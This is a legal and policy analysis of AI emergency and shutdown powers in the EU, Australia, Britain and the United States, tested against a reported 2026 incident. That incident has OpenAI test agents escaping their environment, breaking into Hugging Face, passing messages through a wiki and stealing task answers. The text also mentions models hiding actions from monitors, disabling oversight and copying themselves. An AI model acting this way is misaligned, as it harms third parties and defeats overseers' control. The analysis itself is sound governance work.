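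The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. KIberblick reports that more than 30 companies received requests, mostly companies that were not already talking informally to the Office. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

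In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and the Commission said the company had filed an incident report. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By early December the Commission had not announced any Article 93 measure or Article 101 fine, so its powers beyond information requests remain largely untested.

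### The Hugging Face break-in under both laws

If both laws had been fully in force in July 2026, the break-in would not have met the second condition of Australia's Act. The Act excludes assets outside Australia, and nothing suggests that the break-in affected an Australian hospital, bank or network. The minister could have acted to protect an Australian bank if it had installed a model in which the agents had planted malicious code, but Hugging Face found no sign of such tampering.

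Australia's powers would probably not have applied even if Hugging Face's servers had been in Sydney. A data centre counts as critical if its main job is to store or process important data for governments or for operators of other critical assets, which is not the main job of a public platform for sharing models. The minister could declare such a platform critical, but doing so during an attack would take time. Hugging Face also ended the break-in itself, which shows it was willing and able to respond, so an action direction against it would have been unlawful.

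If the agents had instead broken into a group of Australian hospitals that could not remove them, Part 3A would have let the minister order the hospitals to disconnect the affected systems, or send in ASD, within hours, provided the break-in counted as a cyber security incident. Directions can also cover other assets in the same sectors, which include data storage and processing, so if the agents had been running in a Sydney data centre, its operator could have been ordered to cut them off. But OpenAI was running them on its own research systems, and Part 3A is aimed at the people who own or operate the assets concerned.

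The EU could have reached OpenAI more directly, because the company sells models in Europe. Before 20 July, when nobody had connected the attack to OpenAI, the Commission could have sent questions to every large developer, provided it had heard about the attack. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's role from a company blog post.

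If the Commission had started the urgent route on 21 July, it would have finished between 28 July and 2 August. OpenAI finished its own shutdown on 29 July. If the Commission had started at the alert on 27 June, it would have finished between 4 and 9 July, before the break-in began. But OpenAI probably would not have reported the alert as a serious incident, because its staff thought at the time that stopping the run was unnecessary.

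The larger problem is that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never sold. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the Commission cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. It could have withdrawn GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, from European customers, but the test in OpenAI's own systems would have continued. It might also have evaluated Sol and ordered OpenAI to run it only in properly sealed environments. OpenAI could have argued that such an order was meant to regulate its research, and it is uncertain whether that argument would have succeeded.

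### The case for each design

Australia's choice to protect assets has a strong practical justification, because a minister doesn't need to know which model caused the damage, who built it or whether AI was involved. An order to protect a water company's pumps can work even if nobody finds the attacking agent. The link to essential services also makes the power harder to abuse. A minister who disliked an AI company could not use Part 3A against it without pointing to a serious incident and an affected asset. That is a considerable advantage, given how freely the US government used its export powers in June.

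However, defending an AI agent's targets does not shut the agent down. An agent blocked from 20 hospitals can still attack another, so each hospital needs its own defence. Australia could narrow this gap by designating large AI data centres as critical assets in advance, which would at least cover models running in the country.

Defenders of the EU's design can point out that supervision lets the Commission test a model, ask about its safeguards and get to know the people who run it before an emergency. Its orders can cover all 27 member states at once and require a specific repair. The right to a hearing and the need for an evaluation make mistakes less likely, which matters because a mistaken recall could take a tool away from millions of Europeans.

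These are good arguments for a supervisor, but they don't explain why the law has no faster option for a model that is already causing harm. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, lets the Commission order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models contain no similar power. With such a power, the Commission could pause a model on early evidence and then use the seven to twelve days to find out whether the pause was justified.

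## Britain's general emergency law and the 2026 Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain has no AI statute like the EU's and no equivalent of Australia's Part 3A. If an AI system began shutting down British hospitals, ministers would probably have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general law for disasters such as floods, fuel shortages and terrorist attacks. During 2026 Parliament considered the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and both backbenchers and the government tried to add powers to it that could apply to AI.

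### The Civil Contingencies Act 2004

Part 2 of the Act lets the government make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice. If that would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone. Whoever makes them must be satisfied of three things:

- An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
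- New rules are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it.
- The need for those rules is urgent.

The Act defines an emergency as a situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. A threat to human welfare counts only if it may cause death, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption to health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel.

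An attack that closed hospitals or stopped bank payments would fit this definition whether a person or an AI agent carried it out. Stealing a company's source code would not fit it, however valuable the code was. An attack by an agent with no political aim would not legally count as terrorism, so ministers would have to rely on the threat to human welfare.

Britain's necessity condition is easier to meet than Canada's. The Canadian cabinet lost in court partly because existing laws could have dealt with the protests. A British minister can duplicate an existing power if relying on it, or even finding out whether it applies, would risk serious delay.

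The regulations can ban activities, allow property to be confiscated or destroyed with or without compensation, and let a minister give written or oral directions. Each provision must be appropriate and proportionate to the emergency. The regulations cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison.

The regulations lapse after 30 days even if Parliament approves them, although the government can make new ones. A minister must lay them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days after being laid unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is on a long break, it has to return within five days. Both Houses can amend the regulations, which they cannot do under the public health procedure used in 2020.

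No government is known to have used Part 2, and any use would be hard to miss because the regulations must go before Parliament. The government did not use it even during the pandemic. In March 2020 Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that according to legal advice, the government had known about the virus too early for it to qualify.

### Could it support an order to an AI company?

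Ministers could probably use Britain's general emergency law to have an AI agent disconnected in a real disaster. If an agent running in a data centre near London had locked the patient records of 30 hospitals, a minister could be satisfied that an emergency was occurring, make regulations within hours and order the data centre's operator to disconnect the agent. If the operator refused, the regulations could authorise officials to enter the data centre and disconnect it themselves.

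The law is less clear before harm occurs. If only one alarm in twelve is real, the minister could argue that the alarm itself is a situation that "threatens" serious damage. A company would reply that a false alarm threatens nobody, so the minister must first believe that the model is out of control. Nobody has used Part 2, so no court has had to choose between these readings.

The company could also use Rees-Mogg's argument. Experts have warned ministers about AI emergencies for years, so a judge might ask why the government had not passed a proper law while it had time. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the Act's definition does not require an emergency to be unexpected, and a foreseeable flood would still qualify. But it could lead a judge to examine more closely whether the order was urgent.

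The bigger weakness is practical, because the Act does not require AI companies to prepare and the minister might order a shutdown that nobody had rehearsed. The Act also does little to help officials find out what is happening, since the power to demand answers would come from the same regulations, which require an emergency first. Officials would have to draft those regulations while the attack continued.

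### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued in a report that Britain needed new emergency powers for AI. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes the report's finding that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME in *Preparing for an AI Emergency* that ministers might pull levers and find they were "not really attached to anything".

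The think tank made 34 proposals for an AI bill that the government had promised but not published. Under the proposals, ministers could demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and officials would run regular exercises with them. The power to direct companies would apply during an "acute incident", according to Gevao's summary. A statute would need to define that phrase much more tightly, since it could describe anything from a large data leak to an attack on the power grid.

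The finding is slightly too strong if it means ministers could do nothing, because the 2004 Act would probably cover a catastrophe in progress. But it is right about the earlier and smaller stages of an incident, when demanding information or imposing a one-day pause would be most useful.

Shaffer Shane presented the plan as an alternative to regulating models before release, arguing that Britain should accept that dangerous models will be widely used and prepare for the consequences. TIME suggested that this could help Britain stay on good terms with the Trump administration, which disliked the EU's approach. That may hold only until a minister uses the powers, since ordering an American company to withdraw its main product during a crisis could annoy the administration more than a reporting rule would.

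Ministers were not persuaded at first. In February 2026 an MP asked how the government was preparing for a loss of control over AI. In a written answer in March, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the junior minister Kanishka Narayan described research at the AI Security Institute and up to £27 million of funding for alignment work. Narayan said the government would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps, but did not mention any power to intervene.

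### Alex Sobel's shutdown clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill offered another way to legislate. The government introduced it in November 2025 to update Britain's rules on protecting essential services from cyberattack. In *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, Shelby (2026) calls it the most significant reform of the field in nearly a decade. The bill extends the rules to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' computers, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical.

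Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed new clause 12 (NC12), *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026). The clause would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys, in an "AI security or operational emergency". Eleven other MPs signed the amendment, including two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru member and an independent.

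Such an emergency exists if the minister has reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer system, which under the Bill means one connected with essential activities.
- An AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused or contributed to the compromise, with or without human direction.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

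The clause defines a catastrophic risk as one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister must believe that the compromise has happened and that AI played a part, but need only believe that there is a reasonable likelihood of a catastrophe. In asylum cases, British courts have long used "a reasonable degree of likelihood" to mean a real risk, which can be well below 50%. A court might be stricter when the consequence is closing a data centre, but the phrase clearly sets a lower threshold than "more likely than not".

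Two hypothetical cases show the effect.

| | Agent found inside a water company | Ambiguous alarm about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI system has compromised an essential service | 95% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it has | 15% | 90% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | About 14% | 18% |
| Would NC12 allow a shutdown? | Probably | Probably not |

The ambiguous alarm is the more dangerous of the two, but a minister faced with it could not honestly believe that a compromise had occurred. The clause therefore works best when the attack is obvious and only its consequences are uncertain, and works poorly when nobody yet knows whether there has been an attack, as was the case at OpenAI on 27 June 2026.

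### What the clause would have required

Under NC12, later regulations "may" give a minister the power to order shutdowns, so a government could have passed the clause and never made the regulations. Any such regulations would have had to require data centres used for AI to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a data centre would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it reopened.

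These duties are the best part of the clause. A power over hardware is of little use if the operator cannot tell which servers run the model, and a drill would reveal that problem before an emergency. The clause would also have required a report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency, including systems that escape human oversight.

The safeguards are more uneven. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving a shutdown direction and try to arrange a debate in each House. But the direction would not need Parliament's approval and would not lapse if MPs objected. The 2004 Act gives Parliament a much stronger check within a similar time.

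The clause would also let an operator apply to the High Court, which could change or cancel the requirements and order compensation, but only when officials had used a separate set of enforcement powers. Failing to install the equipment or take part in the drills would be a crime, and if the minister reasonably believed that someone had committed this offence or might be about to, officials could use those powers to close premises and turn systems off. An operator that obeyed a shutdown direction would have no right to compensation under the clause, and would have to rely on ordinary judicial review unless the regulations added a better remedy.

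Read literally, that arrangement treats a reluctant operator better than a cooperative one. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a shutdown, but the text requires only written notice of the action taken, as soon as is reasonably practicable.

The clause also calls the powers a last resort without requiring the minister to try milder measures first. It contains no proportionality test or time limit, though human rights law would supply some of the missing protection. Regulations could fix all of these problems, but Parliament would have to trust that they would.

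Computer Weekly quotes Andrea Miotti, chief executive of ControlAI, which backed the amendment, as saying that the power would also help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The amendment's text does not really support this, because a laboratory secretly training a dangerous model would not meet either of its conditions. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, and the trigger requires a compromise that has already happened.

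MPs debated NC12 with other proposed clauses on 16 June 2026 (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The government had not endorsed NC12, and the Bill went to the House of Lords without it nine days later.

### The August directions on suppliers

On 24 August the government proposed a different power of its own, which would let a minister order organisations that run or support essential services to stop using a particular supplier. The plan adapts the law that Britain used to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The government said it was mainly worried about suppliers with ties to hostile states.

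The proposed text has no such limit. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would allow an order only if the minister considers that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from an organisation's use of another person's goods, services or facilities. The minister must also consider the order necessary and its requirements proportionate. An AI model that a hospital reaches over the internet is plainly a service, and it does not matter whether the supplier or its servers are in Britain.

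This test depends only on the minister's opinion that a risk may exist, so it is easier to meet than any other trigger discussed so far. The minister with the one-in-twelve alarm could easily meet it, so the proportionality requirement would have to prevent most bad orders.

The measures are wide enough to be useful in an AI emergency. A direction could ban or restrict an organisation's use of a service, or make it remove, disable or modify a product. For example, a minister could tell power companies to keep a chatbot but disconnect it from their control systems. Before anyone received a direction, regulations would have to specify them or describe a group that includes them. Parliament would normally approve those regulations first, but an urgent procedure would let them take effect at once for up to 28 days, much as under the public health law.

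Secrecy is the main drawback. The minister would normally consult the organisation receiving the order and the supplier, but could skip this on national security grounds. The minister could also forbid the organisation to reveal that the order existed. Martin reports that the government would have no duty to send the supplier a copy. A public notice would normally name the organisation but might not name the supplier.

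That may make sense for a supplier suspected of spying, but it makes much less sense for an AI developer whose model has a fault, because the developer cannot repair a fault it doesn't know about. Other customers would also keep using the model. If a minister has evidence that a model is leaking hospital records, a dentist who uses the same model would want to know.

Parliament would receive an annual report on how many supplier directions ministers had given and the kinds of service the recipients provided. MPs had already argued about scrutiny of the Bill's other national security directions. A minister told a committee on 10 February that some part of Parliament would be able to examine even redacted directions. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a letter nine days later described laying copies before Parliament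 as only the "default position", with an exception for national security.

In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment that would have let companies appeal to a tribunal against penalties for disobeying a direction. The tribunal would have decided the case afresh, rather than only reviewing whether the minister had acted lawfully. The amendment would not have created the same appeal against the direction itself.

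The Bill also lets ministers direct some regulators. A government factsheet, *Power to direct regulators*, says a minister could, for example, tell the energy or communications regulator to gather information or update its guidance in response to a threat. This power could help when a new AI model makes attacks easier across a whole sector, but it would be too indirect for an attack already under way.

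### Why ministers refused a shutdown power

The Lords began detailed work on the Bill on 1 September. Peers called for emergency powers, including an AI "kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). By mid-September the government had refused. The main argument against a British switch is that the most dangerous systems would be "created in the US" and beyond its reach (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

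This is a good reason not to rely on a shutdown power, but the power would still be useful, because companies also run models in British data centres and an agent could rent servers there as easily as anywhere else. Since a shutdown power would not cover models run abroad, a British law should probably also include powers over the use of foreign models.

*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. This is consistent with refusing a kill switch, because blocking British users from a model does not require control of the machines that run it.

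### The October amendment

On 12 October, Narayan, by then a minister of state, told MPs that the government was drawing up plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. Narayan announced no power to stop a model, but said that ministers were considering changes to the Bill to deal with loss of control, including ways to identify and report "near misses".

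A duty to report near misses, such as agents getting around their restrictions, might have applied to the alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed on 27 June. But the duty would have to cover developers' own research, and the Bill's reporting rules mainly apply to providers of essential services and their suppliers.

The government also used frontier models for defence. In two trials, officials used them to find and fix weaknesses in government software. They dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in 548 code repositories, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme. Such repairs reduce the harm from any attacker, including those whose computers British ministers cannot reach.

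On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how such incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Industry consultation and secondary legislation would follow.

In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticises the clause and describes it as much more ambitious. He says ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run tests themselves, with sanctions for those that refused. A developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model. Smith also complains that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine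 it.

The complaint about scrutiny is fair, particularly since later regulations would settle much of the detail. The powers themselves are easier to defend, because inspection and testing don't interrupt anyone's service, and a minister who has already tested a model is less likely to shut down the wrong one. But these are powers to investigate, and neither account of the clause describes a power to order a company to stop a model that was causing harm.

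ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expected the Bill to become law in late 2026 but to change little in practice until around 2028, because most of its duties depend on further regulations. In an emergency before then, ministers might have to choose between using the 2004 Act, passing a new statute in a few days, and asking the company to act voluntarily.

### Models that run abroad

The US government could order Anthropic to restrict its models in June because the company, its staff and most of its assets were within reach of American law. Smith points out that Britain, by contrast, has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American and can run its models in many countries.

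A British minister therefore has three options for dealing with a model hosted abroad: order British organisations to stop using it, order internet companies to block it, or direct the developer's British office and hope that the parent company obeys. None of these physically stops the model, so for most practical purposes Britain can only restrict the model's use in Britain.

Whether that is enough depends on how the model causes harm. If a foreign model gives British hospitals dangerous advice about drug doses, telling the hospitals to stop using it removes the danger. If criminals in Britain use it to write attack tools, blocking their access helps until they find a way around the block. If an agent in Virginia is attacking the hospitals, a ban on using the model would achieve nothing, because the agent can attack them whether or not they are the developer's customers.

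A company might still obey a British order even if Britain could not enforce it against the company's servers. Large developers have British staff, customers and contracts to protect, and few would want to be seen as responsible for an attack on a hospital. But if the US government told the company to keep the model running, the British minister could threaten it with little beyond the loss of the British market.

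A broad power to cut off foreign models could also make companies more cautious about launching in Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, against 11% in the EU. If the power led them to hold back more models, British security staff would have to defend their systems without the newest tools while attackers abroad used them.

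Britain also depends on foreign companies for information. Narayan said ministers had been working with the developers and the US government to keep the AI Security Institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. Developers give that access voluntarily, so they could withdraw it if a minister used a new power clumsily. A legal right to test models would reduce this dependence, but only for companies with enough business in Britain to make complying worthwhile.

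### The Hugging Face break-in under British law

Suppose that all of these powers had been in force in July 2026, including the regulations that NC12 would have needed.

| Power | Could a minister have used it? | Would it have stopped the agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act | No, because the break-in did not threaten serious damage in Britain | No |
| NC12 | No, because it met none of the main conditions | No |
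| August supplier directions | Possibly, against the use of OpenAI's or Hugging Face's services | No |
| October amendment | Possibly, to investigate OpenAI | Only if testing had exposed the problem earlier |

The break-in meets almost none of NC12's conditions. Nothing suggests that it compromised a British essential service, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The research model behind most of the activity was not available to the public, so it would not have counted as "used or deployed". The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but a British minister could not have shut down the American computers on which OpenAI was testing it.

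The supplier directions could have been useful on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and nobody knew who was responsible. A minister could have told power companies and hospitals to stop installing models downloaded from Hugging Face until somebody had checked the files for tampering. The risk was real enough to meet the low trigger, and a pause of a few days would have caused little disruption. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models, so a longer ban would have been hard to justify as proportionate.

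After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, a minister could also have ordered essential services to stop using GPT-5.6 Sol, but that order would have been much harder to defend. The model had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, so its escape was weak evidence about the version that a hospital was using to summarise letters.

The government's October amendment might have helped most, but only if it had already been in use for some months. If inspectors had asked OpenAI in May how it kept test agents off the internet, they might have heard about the agent that had just gone online without permission. Or they might have received a reassuring answer, because OpenAI's managers did not yet understand what their agents were doing. The inspectors' right to ask about a research model that no British company could buy would also have depended on regulations that nobody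 had written.

If the agents had attacked British hospitals instead, ministers could have declared an emergency under the 2004 Act, ordered the hospitals to disconnect their systems, and ordered internet providers to block the addresses the attacks came from. But they would still have had to ask OpenAI or the White House to have the agents switched off.

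## Proposed shutdown powers in Congress and California

The United States, where most frontier developers are based, has no law written specifically to shut down a dangerous AI model either. American politicians have proposed several since July 2026. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down its model. In November, California's governor recommended a similar power for the state.

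### Which companies the federal bill covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. Their press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents it as a response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the June export order against Anthropic. But the bill fits neither incident very well, and its text, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a drafting date of 13 July, a week before anyone connected the break-in to OpenAI.

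The bill applies to a "covered technology", meaning an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also be a "covered entity", which has three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or one that incorporates it.
- It makes the technology available to others, for example as a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

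A company is exempt if it runs or supplies the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The amount of computing power a developer can use before reaching a dollar threshold depends on the price of computing. If an hour on one chip costs $2, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. If the price falls to $1, a developer can use twice as much computing power before the law applies. The EU's threshold is a fixed number of operations, so price changes don't affect it. However, the Secretary would have to update both definitions every year and could correct for falling prices.

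The revenue condition is odder because it may exempt every new model until at least the January after its release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025 and would be exempt for the rest of 2026 if the $500 million must come from the particular model that has gone wrong. A court would probably avoid that result by counting revenue from all of a company's covered models together.

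The condition also leaves out smaller companies that run someone else's large model, such as the firm in the hacking example from Colgan and colleagues. The bill would cover the original developer, who could not stop the adapted copy. The data centre's owner could disconnect the machines, but probably doesn't "operate" the model as the bill uses the word.

### Models that a company keeps for itself

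OpenAI used the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack only internally. Whether the Secretary could have ordered OpenAI to stop it depends on what "such technology" means in the conditions about supplying others and earning revenue. If the phrase means one particular model, the Secretary cannot give orders about a model without outside users. If it means covered models in general, OpenAI qualifies because it sells GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Secretary can give orders about any large model the company runs.

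The broader reading seems to me better supported by the drafting, because the definition of covered technology does not require a release and the narrower reading would also exempt new commercial models.

The sponsors' press release supports the opposite reading, because it describes the bill as dealing with incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue. On either reading, the bill would not cover a company that sold no large models and used one only for its own research or trading.

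This gap could soon matter more. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. On the narrower reading, the Secretary would have no power over a model that a company kept internal because it judged the model too dangerous to sell. The Secretary could close the gap in the yearly update of the definitions, but someone would have to notice the gap first.

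### The four kinds of incident

The Secretary can give an order only after a "covered incident", and the bill lists four kinds.

| Covered incident | Minimum harm | Did it happen in the Hugging Face break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down | None | No public sign of it |
| Conduct the developer or operator did not intend, causing death or economic damage | 10 deaths or $100 million | No public sign of it |
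| A model hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system | None | Unclear |
| A "loss-of-control scenario" | None | Arguably |

Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes a loss-of-control scenario as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Under the bill's text, a scenario counts only if the model pursues a *goal* that the developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI's agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI intended, which was to solve the test tasks, but they did so by breaking into other people's servers, which OpenAI did not want.

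The government could reply that stealing the answers was itself an unintended goal. It could also point to the bill's examples of loss of control, which include a model altering safety restrictions without permission. That is a decent argument, but a drafter could remove the doubt by writing "goal or action".

Three of the four kinds of incident have no minimum level of harm. Under a literal reading, a shopping assistant that steered customers towards more expensive products against its operator's wishes would count as a loss of control. The company would have to report it within 15 days of learning of it, and the Secretary could then issue an order. If a developer's agents carried out 100 million tasks a day and pursued an unintended goal in one out of every 10 million, the developer would have to send the department about 3,650 reports a year, and the serious incidents would be hard to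 find among them.

### When does a test stop being a test?

None of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers try to provoke bad behaviour in tests and would probably test less if each bad result could lead to a shutdown. But it also excludes some of the evidence the bill's supporters rely on. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, backed the bill by citing controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

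The Hugging Face break-in began as a structured test. OpenAI could argue that it remained one throughout, because the agents were still working on the tasks they had been set. The government would answer that an attack on a company that never agreed to take part cannot be part of a test. The bill's wording favours the government, because it defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents had left theirs. A court would probably expect "other structured testing" to take place in a controlled environment too.

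The attacks on OpenAI's own research systems are harder to classify. The agents had left the test environment but were still on OpenAI's internal network, which the company could say was a controlled setting. Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a model reaches any system outside the approved test would settle both cases.

To stop the research model on 20 July, the government would therefore have needed to establish that the bill covers internal models, that the test had ended, and that the agents had an unintended goal. If it had a 70% chance on each point, and the three were independent, it would succeed on all of them about 34% of the time. Few companies would fight such an order during a crisis, but one that wanted to keep its model running could contest any of the three points.

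### A power that starts after the incident

The bill sets different triggers for preparing to intervene and for intervening. When writing the technical rules, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to prepare graduated measures for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. The power to give an order begins only when the Secretary "determines that a covered incident has occurred".

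An opinion test like this is usually easy to meet, but this one requires the Secretary to conclude that something has already happened. An honest Secretary could not determine that from an alarm that is real only one time in twelve. The government would therefore have no power to make the company use the equipment it has for slowing its model down.

Several of the covered incidents are warnings, so the wording is less restrictive than it first looks. A model caught disabling its monitoring in ordinary use meets the trigger even if it has harmed nobody. The Secretary has to wait for ten deaths or $100 million of damage only when there is no sign of concealment, sabotage or loss of control.

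The June dispute over Fable 5 concerned a way around the model's safeguards and involved no such sign. The sponsors say that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" and that their bill addresses the problem. Based on the public evidence, however, the Secretary could not have used the bill against Fable 5. The bill also does not limit the export power, so officials could still have sent the same letter.

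The bill does give the Secretary one useful power before anyone understands an incident, which is to subpoena testimony and documents. The text does not require a covered incident to have occurred first, although the department might have to show that it was investigating something within the bill's scope.

### What the Secretary could order

The Secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither has a veto. The action ordered must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident.

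Companies would have to maintain four technical abilities:

- to stop the model from producing answers
- to end users' access
- to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- to shut the model down

The press release also lists throttling as an ability companies must maintain. The bill only requires the Secretary to consider mandating it, along with disabling a capability and moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. If the final rules left those measures out, a company could comply with only fairly blunt controls. An order to throttle would still be lawful, because the list of possible orders is open-ended, but the company might be unable to carry it out.

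The deadlines are also in the wrong order. The department must write its binding rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but has 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the model did). It must also tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The department must then verify this through an audit, an inspection or other technical evidence. This check is one of the bill's best features, because an outside inspector might have found the saved version that OpenAI's first sweep missed in July.

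The bill calls for the Secretary to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but not when using the emergency power. An order could be proportionate to the incident and still harm hospitals that rely on the model. The Secretary could ask the health department for advice, but would not have to.

### Objecting to an order, and ignoring one

If the Secretary had issued an order at noon on Monday 20 July 2026, the company's timetable would have been as follows.

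| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Noon, 22 July | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider |
| 27 July, if the company asked at the last moment | Last day for the Secretary's answer; silence counts as a refusal |
| 18 September | Last day to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order |

The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it. That is reasonable in an emergency, but 48 hours is very little time for a company whose staff are still looking for copies of the model. The bill doesn't appear to make the company wait for the Secretary's answer before going to court, so a company with a strong case could sue on the first day. The court could normally suspend the order while it considered the challenge.

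Court review would be stronger than it was for the June export order. The ordinary rules against arbitrary decisions by federal agencies would presumably apply, since the bill does not exclude them. But the court has no deadline to rule and the order never expires, so an order given on 20 July could still be in force a year later without approval from a judge or Congress. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and gives Congress no vote.

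A company that ignored an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other breaches, such as failing to maintain the technical controls, carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue condition, $20 million is nearly 15 times its average daily revenue. The maximum over a year is $7.3 billion, so a company earning much more than that from its model could in theory pay the penalties and keep ignoring the order. But the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and executives would be much less willing to defy a judge.

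The bill does not treat a technical defect in a switch as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. On a literal reading, a company that received an order, found that a software fault had disabled its switch, and took 29 days to repair it would owe nothing. The penalty could otherwise have reached $580 million. The grace period is reasonable for a fault found in a routine drill, but much less so when the fault keeps a dangerous model running.

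### Critics and supporters

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal site Lawfare on 20 October, argue that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who orders a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The article followed a summer of incidents and growing public alarm. It cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

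Lieu had argued the opposite when he introduced the bill, saying that it would give the federal government "clear authority and process". He is right about who gives the order, because the bill names the Secretary, the agency and the officials to consult. The criticism is stronger on what an order shuts off, because the bill never defines "shut down". The term might cover only the copies that customers use, or also internal copies, saved versions, models derived from the original and training still in progress. The criticism is strongest on when an order is justified, given the doubts about goals, tests and unreleased models.

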